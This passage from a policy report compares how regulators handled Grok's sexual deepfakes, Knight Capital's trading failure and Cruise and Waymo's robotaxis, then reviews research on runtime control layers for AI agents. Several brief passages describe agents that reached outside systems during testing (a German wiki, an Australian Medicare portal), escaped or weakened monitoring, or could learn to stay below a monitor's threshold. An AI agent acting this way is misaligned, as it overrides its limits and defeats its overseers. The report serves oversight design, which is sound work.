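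The Commission's announcement, reproduced in Mann's *EC probes Grok, X* (2026), raised the possibility of a faster option, interim measures, "in the absence of meaningful adjustments". An official told the *Guardian* that X's changes had not convinced the Commission, according to the report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* (2026). Yet Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission saw no need for immediate measures. These positions are hard to reconcile unless officials thought the worst of the problem was over.

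IT-Online notes that opening the case also relieved national authorities of their own DSA powers over the same matter. X therefore avoids a separate DSA case in each country, but DSA enforcement on the matter now depends on one investigation. By 3 December, more than ten months later, the Commission had announced no outcome. It had already fined X €120 million in an earlier DSA case, so a reluctance to punish X at all does not fully explain the delay.

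### Data protection law

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so data protection law can apply as soon as a chatbot alters it, even if no one shares the result. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. They concern Grok's development and deployment, including whether it had appropriate safeguards, so they can probably cover the standalone service, which Ofcom could not.

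Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) leads supervision of X across the EU because the company has a base in Ireland. Its inquiry covers only Grok's functions within X, so it is narrower than the ICO's in that respect. It will examine whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's photographs, built data protection into the design, and carried out the required impact assessment. X could be fined up to 4 percent of its global turnover, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026).

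Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster to a conclusion, finding in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

| Route | Legal basis | Days from 2 January to formal action | Known effect on the running system | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National blocks | Child pornography and cybercrime laws in the Philippines; orders by communications authorities in Indonesia and Malaysia | 8 to 14 | Cut off national access; xAI committed to removing tools in the Philippines | All lifted by 1 February |
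| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | 10 | X repaired its age checks; no change to Grok clearly due to the case | Open, limited to illegal content |
| European Commission | DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | 24 | None known | Open |
| UK and Irish data protection regulators | UK data protection law; Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 of the EU's data protection regulation | 32 and 45 | None known | No outcome announced |

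In March, three teenage victims from Tennessee also asked a California court for an immediate order banning Grok from producing sexual images of children. Such an order would affect the product more directly than a fine would.

### What made the company change the filters

Only X and xAI could change what Grok produced, so their filters were the means of reducing the abuse. It is uncertain why the companies changed those filters.

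The subscriber limit on 9 January came before any country had blocked Grok and before any of the formal investigations. Press coverage, private contact from regulators and the prospect of a British ban were evidently enough to get a weak measure. The broader restriction followed five days later. By then, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its case, and the UK had announced that it would bring its new criminal offence into force. California's investigation began on the same day as the broader restriction. These events were too close together for their dates to show which pressure mattered most.

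The later cases could not have directly caused the January announcement, though the threat of them may have influenced it. The Commission opened its case 12 days after the announcement, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission had been in contact with X since the first media reports.

Some evidence suggests that the law mattered apart from any regulator's investigation. X restricted the images where they were illegal, and a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit the restriction to those places. The Philippine agreement is the best evidence that blocking had an effect, because xAI made its commitment while the block was in force.

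It is also unclear how much the abuse declined. The January counts mostly covered public posts on X, while IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June on material still hosted on Grok's platform. The June report shows that the restrictions had not ended the problem, but it cannot be compared with the January counts to calculate a percentage decline.

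### A ban eleven months later

Regulators could make little use of the AI Act in January. Its list of prohibited practices did not include making intimate images without consent, its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Heise described the Commission as having no direct leverage over systems like Grok, which is why the Commission approached the chatbot through the platform.

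Legislators added two bans to the Digital Omnibus, which was already under discussion to postpone the high-risk rules. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The law was adopted on 8 July and the bans apply from 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

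A ban limited to apps built to "nudify" images of people would not have covered Grok. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new rules also cover systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images because reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards are missing. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Because the test is what users can get from the product, a filter that worked at launch may not be enough once people learn to get round it.

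Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI built into very large platforms, so Grok on X should come under its supervision. The standalone Grok app should too, if xAI built it on its own model.

Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. Her complaint about enforcement is fair, but the DSA case concerns Grok's use on X, and better enforcement of the DSA would not reach every small website that digitally undresses people. Virkkunen defended the ban differently, arguing that "removing content after the harm is done" was not nearly enough. The ban lets authorities act against the tool before anyone publishes an image.

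On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent. When reporters uploaded a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent person, no site rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

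The reporters could not prove a breach this way, because the ban protects identifiable people and their test picture did not show a real person. A regulator would face the same difficulty. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full visibility into how the sites process uploads, or legally protecting tests that use real photographs people have donated. The second would be simpler, since it would work even if a site's operator ignored the regulator.

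If a site were shut down, another operator could offer the same service, because at least two of the websites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This makes the services that lead people to the sites a sensible target. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission used the DSA on 2 December to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudifier apps. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so national authorities began enforcing the ban without final guidelines.

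## Automated trading and driverless cars: regimes with power over running machines

Regulators investigating Grok had to pressure X to change the chatbot. In two older fields, the law controls running machines more directly. Trading firms must build automatic limits into the software that sends their orders, and California can restrict or suspend the permit a driverless car operates under.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

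On 1 August 2012, software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended share orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. A technician had installed new code on seven servers in the firm's order router but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and had not retested the function. Orders that reached the eighth server therefore switched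 on Power Peg, which kept buying or selling after they were complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. During the incident, Knight took on an average of nearly $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second. The limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

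Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Like OpenAI's staff in June 2026, they had no rule telling them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight was already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, which was meant to prevent this. The rule was adopted in 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded they were sufficient, but it had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It never considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

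The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty more than 14 months after the incident, in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of Knight's trading loss, which was surely the stronger lesson for other firms. An AI developer, however, does not automatically lose money when its agent damages somebody else's server.

### Limits before each order

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to a market, including those that let customers trade through that access. Their controls must block any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that exceed price or size limits or appear to be duplicates.

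The SEC lets each firm set its own thresholds but requires it to review its controls at least once a year. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Nobody noticed the wording, which suggests that certification can add little when the review behind it is weak. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the brokerage industry's own regulator, also points to a rule requiring people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register.

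The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists controls that firms trading by algorithm must have, and the Knight case gives an idea of what each could achieve:

| Control | Requirement | Likely effect on a fault like Knight's |
|---|---|---|
| Price, value and volume limits (Article 15) | Block orders outside set limits | Small, because Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares |
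| Message limit (Article 15) | Prevent an excessive number of messages to the market | Large, because the router sent millions of orders |
| Execution throttle (Article 15) | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Large, because the router kept repeating orders it had already filled |
| Real-time alerts (Article 16) | Alert staff within five seconds | Useful, though Knight averaged about 7,400 trades every five seconds |
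| Kill function (Article 12) | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all markets | Partial, because it cannot reverse completed trades |

The throttle is the most useful of these for a runaway machine because it stops the system first and then requires a person to decide whether to restart it. Knight's system kept running until somebody worked out how to stop it.

Several less prominent provisions make these controls usable in an emergency. A firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Somebody independent of the trader must monitor the algorithm, and the regulator must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm may override its controls to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for that trade alone, after its risk managers have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. The firm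 must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must test its arrangements every year. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires a way to interrupt a high-risk system, is much less detailed.

### Halting the whole market

Exchanges can also stop trading, even if no firm has noticed a fault. Under the current rules of the US stock exchanges, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. These two halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. The exchanges used the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020.

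A halt of this kind responds to price movements, so nobody has to find the cause first. But it would miss many faults. Knight bought and sold in roughly equal amounts, which would have had little effect on the index as a whole, yet it helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent. Limits on individual stocks are better suited to that sort of error.

EU trading venues must also monitor orders in real time. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective, with the same five-second maximum. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to publish their policies for managing volatility but lets them keep the exact parameters secret, which makes it harder for a trader to stay just below a limit. The same arrangement could suit monitors for AI models, since a model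 might learn to avoid crossing a threshold it had read about.

### Cruise and the loss of a permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them to the public. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held both when one of its robotaxis seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit the woman and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

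Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw at the meeting ended before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, but that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging aloud.

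On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV didn't have to identify the faulty code or prove that another crash was likely. Cruise had to take its driverless cars off California's roads, and the California State Assembly still lists it as the only company that has lost both permits.

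The DMV took 22 days to act because it relied on the company for evidence. But its power over the permit let it respond effectively once it thought the company had not been fully candid. The European Commission can fine an AI provider for withholding information, but a fine takes longer and leaves the model running in the meantime.

California has since added measures less drastic than suspending a whole fleet. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Some rules took effect at once and others are being phased in. Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

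Local emergency officials can also electronically declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Few other rules give an outsider such quick control over someone else's running machines, although the company still has to relay the instruction.

### Reporting crashes without deciding who caused them

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. A company has five days to report a driverless-car crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, mainly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

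The five days begin when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a news report, even if it has not verified the information. The company must report the crash if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, without having to decide whether its software was to blame. The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, depends on at least a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident. A company that fails to report to NHTSA risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

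Until 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often didn't begin its follow-up until several days later. Most companies were also contacting the agency directly after notable crashes. For example, according to NHTSA (2026), Waymo, which runs the country's largest robotaxi service, told the agency on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had hit a child near a school that day, and filed the required report on 28 January. Designers of AI reporting rules could bear in mind that a deadline much shorter than the regulator's own reaction time has little benefit.

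Critics think the 2025 changes went too far for cars that only assist a driver. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that these cars' makers no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Their reports were already incomplete, since most such cars belong to private owners and, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges, a maker with little remote data may never hear about a crash. A company that records more can therefore appear to have more crashes. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone, because they omit the distance driven, a figure that California's new rules require.

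### A recall that did not hold

When a manufacturer in the United States finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it must notify NHTSA and repair them free of charge. For a driverless car the repair is usually new software, so a recall may not require taking any car to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and can tell which software each one has, which makes recalls even simpler.

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) lists one case in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five more on 19 April, and seven cars that drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said that the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

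The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of the recall record. This was very quick compared with ordinary car recalls.

The repair did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 on 5 November. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

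On 11 November, six days after the Highway 101 incident, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways by modifying its permit, which let the company keep serving city streets. A spokesman called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo must demonstrate an effective correction before the department will lift the restriction. After the ban, the company also stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

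Waymo issued two more recalls that month, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed lanes, and by 30 November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, which is a good interim measure.

Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, a restriction like this may make passengers who switch to ordinary taxis less safe. But the figure comes from the company, and an average over all driving is weak evidence of the danger to a road worker behind the cones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, relays Waymo's point that the Highway 101 incident caused no collision or injury, but the DMV was right to act before one occurred.

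### Who checks the repair

Waymo's trouble with school buses lasted longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason the investigation was opened. The incident fell outside mandatory reporting, which covers crashes, because the car had not hit anything.

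The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who headed NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped. Waymo believed its recent software fixes were enough and refused to suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed a recall on 10 December, when every affected car already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

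The violations continued, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked on 6 November 2026, almost a year after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. By then, most of the reported incidents dated from after the installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Closer attention to school buses may account for some of the later reports, but the fix did not end the problem.

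NHTSA checks the paperwork sooner. When Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they might drive into standing water, its first report contained no final remedy, and NHTSA (2026) required an amended report. Establishing whether a remedy works on the road is harder. A regulator could require a company to replay its recorded failures through the new software and report any recurrence for the next six months. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity testing two days after its July repairs, which shows that AI developers need a similar check.

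### The conditions these regimes rely on

Both regimes can act quickly because the law has settled several matters in advance. A broker needs a registration and a robotaxi company needs a permit, and each can lose it. The machines perform a narrow range of actions, such as sending an order or changing lanes, so lawmakers and engineers can set measurable limits on them. Companies must keep or report data even if nobody suspects a fault. A particular person is also responsible, such as the chief executive who certifies the controls or the employee authorized to switch an algorithm back on.

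General-purpose AI meets these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Position for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| A permit the authority can suspend | None in the EU or under US federal law, though the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| A narrow set of actions | Absent for the model, but possible for a particular product built on it |
| Measurable limits | Available for volume, spending and access; mostly lacking for whether an action is right |
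| Mandatory data | Incident reports under some laws, but no routine reports of use |
| A named responsible person | Up to the company in most cases |

The number of companies is not the obstacle. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test driverless cars with a safety driver, about as many as the AI companies that received the Commission's questions in August 2026.

### Limits for open-ended actions

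A share order is a few numbers that software can check in a fraction of a second. An AI agent's next action might be an email, a database query or a piece of code, and the same action can be harmless in one setting and criminal in another. OpenAI's incidents show roughly how much trading-style limits could still catch.

A simple cap on messages to any one site would probably have kept OpenAI's agents from taking over the German wiki. No volume limit would have caught the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal, because it did so little there, but a rule against running commands on outside servers might have.

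Harm is also harder to measure. Knight could have calculated its exposure in dollars second by second. The provider of software that sorts job applications can count rejections, but whether they are unfair depends on who applied and what the job required. With Grok, the decisive fact was whether the person in the photograph had consented, which the request did not reveal.

Measurable limits therefore work much better for particular uses of a model than for the model as a whole. For example, a company can cap the payments its purchasing agent makes in an hour, but it would be hard to write a useful numerical limit for everything a general-purpose model might do.

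### Stopping a model that many companies use

A provider that hosts its own model has much the same technical control over it as Waymo has over its cars. It can change the model for everyone or cut off a single customer. It has no such control over copies of an open-weight model.

When Waymo left the freeways, its passengers could take slower routes or another taxi, but switching off a widely used AI model could disable a hospital's records assistant along with the agent causing trouble. California's restriction on freeways is therefore a better precedent than a full recall. A regulator could order a provider to withdraw the model's web access or ability to run code and leave the rest working. The EU's trading rules add the useful precaution of planning and testing a shutdown before anyone needs it.

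Driverless-car rules also deal more sensibly with unreleased machines. NHTSA's reporting duty expressly covers prototypes, and California requires a permit for testing, because a prototype on a public road can hurt people whether or not it is for sale. The AI Act's research exemption depends largely on whether a model has reached the market. For AI agents, the equivalent of being on a public road would be the ability to reach other people's systems. OpenAI might not have applied for a permit under such a rule, because it believed its evaluation environment was closed. But a duty to report would have begun as soon as its staff found that agents had reached the internet in May.

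AI agents also have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can see every broker's orders, reject them or halt trading, even if the broker's own controls have failed. An agent can act through thousands of websites and services, and the operator of each can see only a small part of what the agent is doing.

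## What control of AI agents during operation would require

No exchange stands between an AI agent and the services it uses, so a company that wants the kind of protection an exchange provides has to put its own checks there. More testing before release would be simpler, but a failure too rare to show up in tests can still happen often when an agent acts millions of times a day.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

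Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test actions without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

At two million actions a day, this still allows up to 2,000 failures daily. The real number could be far lower, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about six million clean tests, as many actions as the agent performs in three days. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the general formula. For large tests, dividing three by the number of clean tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate per action.

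The calculation assumes that real use resembles the test and that each action is a roughly independent trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats both as conditions for any such claim. An agent that handled English invoices well in testing may do worse with Polish ones. And 3,000 actions from 30 long tasks provide less evidence than 3,000 separate tasks would, because one early mistake can affect everything after it.

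Published test results can be hard to use in the formula. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), some developers count a task with up to 30 attempts as a single result, and a reported 0 percent without the number of trials does not even show that there were no failures.

Kaur nonetheless sees real value in safety tests. About 300 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, and a well-designed test can do much more. If 90 percent of unsafe systems fail a test but only 10 percent of safe ones do, passing it once is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. Such tests work for dangers that testers can already describe, but they help less with mistakes nobody has thought of, which somebody has to catch while the agent is working.

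### A payment request arrives

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent tries to pay a supplier's $3,800 invoice. No single product performs every check described here, but several papers from 2026 cover the individual checks.

The control layer first establishes which agent is making a request and who authorised it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a scheme in which a person signs a mandate naming the agent's cryptographic key, the services it may deal with, the actions it may take, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Each request then carries a mark showing whether the agent is acting within its mandate or a person has approved this particular action, so an investigator could tell which had happened after a wrong payment.

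The layer then checks permission. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that every request passes through. The proxy checks each request against a mandate, which lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on each, and whether a request can go ahead automatically or must wait for a person to approve it. The mandate can also set a quota, such as a monthly total. The proxy blocks anything the mandate does not cover. If the agent delegates work to another agent, it can pass on no more authority than it has.

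An example in *Provable Authority* (2026) shows how the amount and recipient of a payment can affect whether an AI agent needs approval. The agent may pay $3,800 to an established supplier by itself, but two authorised people must approve a $50,000 payment to a new supplier because it exceeds $25,000. They approve a digital fingerprint of the exact transaction, so changing the account number afterwards invalidates the approval.

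Budget checks need to account for simultaneous requests. If $1,000 remains and the agent sends two requests for $600 at once, each could pass on its own even though together they exceed the budget. The protocol in *AESP* (2026) avoids this by reserving the money as part of the check. However, it allows a payment if any one of the agent's active policies permits it, so a single lax policy can override several strict ones.

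### Checking the action against the path so far

The $3,800 payment may satisfy all these rules and still be wrong because of something the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the agent's whole path:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the list of steps it has completed, and s\* is the action it proposes next. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have seen confidential data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

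An ordinary access rule depends only on A and the type of action. Suppose the purchasing agent may read the company's confidential price list and email suppliers. Each action is harmless alone, and an access rule permits both. But an agent that reads the list and then emails a supplier may be leaking the prices. A policy that includes P can give the same email a low score before the agent has read the list and a high score afterwards. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also treats checks on single actions as necessary but not always sufficient.

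The shared record matters when two agents are involved, because somebody has to be able to see what both have done. One agent may hold confidential information about a merger while another trades shares, and neither breaks a rule until they exchange work.

The control layer combines the policies' scores into the chance that the action violates at least one of them. With scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. This calculation treats the policies as independent, which they often are not. If the same fact led ten policies to each produce a score of 0.05, the combined score would be 0.40, and the control layer might block a legitimate payment.

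Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in their reference system measure seriousness and are not tested probabilities. Turning them into probabilities would require many recorded paths in which people had marked the real violations, and not enough of these records exist yet. In practice, most policies are simple yes-or-no rules, such as requiring approval before any external payment, and these work without calibrated scores.

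### A batch of valid payments

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a financial example of harmless steps that add up to a harmful sequence. A company approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, with one alternative recipient for each, and lets the agent make at most one substitution. The company later decides to replace the recipient of the 12 units, but the payments fall due before the payment service can verify that decision.

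The control layer could cap the total value of substitutions. The cap must be at least 12 units to allow the largest approved substitution. But a compromised agent could then send the 12-unit payment to its old recipient and substitute the recipients of all three 4-unit payments. All 24 units would go to the wrong recipients, even though the company had approved each one. If the control layer permits only one substitution, the worst loss falls to 16 units.

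No rule can reduce the loss further without new information, because the company also approved the plan of paying the old recipient of the 12 units and substituting one of the smaller recipients. The payment service cannot yet identify that plan as the wrong one. Waiting for confirmation would remove the risk where the deadline allows. When Zheng and colleagues tested the two limits on adapted payment data, counting substitutions reduced the worst-case loss by roughly 3 to 17 percent, depending on the data. That is a modest gain for a well-designed control, and the rules in this case are unusually clear.

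### Allow, block or refer

Kaptein and colleagues describe a control layer that can let an action pass, block it and end the task, or pause while it warns the agent or asks a person.

An approval can also go out of date before anyone acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, which needs a senior employee's approval. The paper's controller records the facts behind each approval and cancels the permission to pay if any of those facts changes. It checks again immediately before the payment, and no new information may enter between the check and the payment.

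In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. Bhadane and colleagues compared the controller with a system designed never to recheck anything, so the replay illustrates how the controller works but does not show that it outperforms a good existing system.

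### Log, alert and reverse

The control layer should record refused payments as well as allowed ones, because a run of refusals can reveal a compromised agent. In Racioppi's design, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. An outside service regularly timestamps the log. An auditor can then check the log without trusting the company, although the company could still suppress an entry before the next timestamp.

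*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds the matched rule and a fingerprint of the rulebook to each record. An investigator can then tell whether a bad payment got through because the rule was wrong or because somebody had changed it.

Alerts must reach someone who can stop the agent, as the unread emails at Knight Capital showed. Undoing an agent's actions also takes preparation. In Bhadane and colleagues' approach, an engineer labels each type of action in advance as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and the controller applies stricter checks to the irreversible ones.

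AI agents have sometimes weakened or escaped their monitoring, so the control layer and its log must be kept where the agent cannot change them. Kaptein and colleagues count a check as enforcement only if the agent cannot skip it, and they accept that an agent able to write and run code may find a way around even these checks.

### Results from a simulated bank and simulated robots

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) provides the best evidence for checking payments. People in a public competition had tried to persuade an AI agent to send money to recipients its rules did not permit. Uchibeke replayed their attempts against 14 models in a simulated bank. Without a separate check, the agents made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs. With a check before each transfer, they made none in 69,297 runs, and more than 25,000 payments still went through.

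Those 69,297 runs came from only 790 of the competitors' sessions, and attempts within a session resemble one another. Uchibeke therefore gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.38 percent per session, almost 90 times the limit of about 0.004 percent obtained by treating each run as independent. Two sessions also produced half of the forbidden transfers, so the comparison rests on fewer distinct attacks than the totals suggest.

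Uchibeke works for the company that developed the check, but published the data and scoring code. The result is believable mainly because the task is easy for ordinary software, which can compare a recipient with a list every time. The check cannot tell whether an approved supplier delivered the goods.

Supervising an action while it happens is harder than checking it beforehand. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a control layer for robots. The layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions before they began. Other systems that checked actions beforehand were just as good at this, but they did not detect problems that arose later. When conditions changed during a task, 90.7 percent of the control layer's recovery attempts succeeded. It also reduced the share of unsafe actions that continued from 100 to 22.2 percent, which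 would still be too many for a robot working near people.

### Conformity as a failure rate

Even a good control layer will miss some failures, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) proposes that a company certify an AI system's failure rate for a stated mix of tasks, with a confidence level and an expiry date. A regulator would set an error budget, which limits how often the certification process may certify a bad system.

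For example, a company might use an agent to match invoices to purchase orders. The company declares which kinds of invoices the agent handles and commits to a mismatch rate below 5 percent. An auditor then checks 400 invoices. Under deVadoss's figures, the agent passes if it made at most 11 mistakes, or 2.75 percent. This limit is below 5 percent to allow for luck, so that an agent whose true rate was 5 percent or more would pass at most 2.5 percent of the time. An agent with a true rate of 2 percent would pass about 90 percent of the time.

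The certificate would cover one exact version of the agent, including its instructions and tools, and might expire after 50,000 invoices. Until then, the company would keep monitoring mistakes. If the monitor raised an alarm, the agent changed or the certificate expired, human clerks would take over.

The monitor reacts faster when the problem is worse. In deVadoss's simulations, when the failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 percent, the monitor always raised an alarm, after an average of 55 further tasks. When the rate rose only to 8 percent, still well over the limit, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 tasks in only 45 percent of runs.

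The error budget matters because companies update agents often, and each new version needs a new certificate. An agent that is certified every week gets about 24 chances in half a year to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds in which about 30 percent of versions were just bad enough to fail:

| Allowance for wrongly certifying a bad version | Acceptable versions that passed | Chance of at least one wrong certificate in 24 rounds |
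|---|---|---|
| A fresh 5 percent each time | 94 percent | 23 percent |
| Half the previous allowance each time | 21 percent | 1 percent |
| An allowance that grows again after each certificate | 92 percent | 34 percent |

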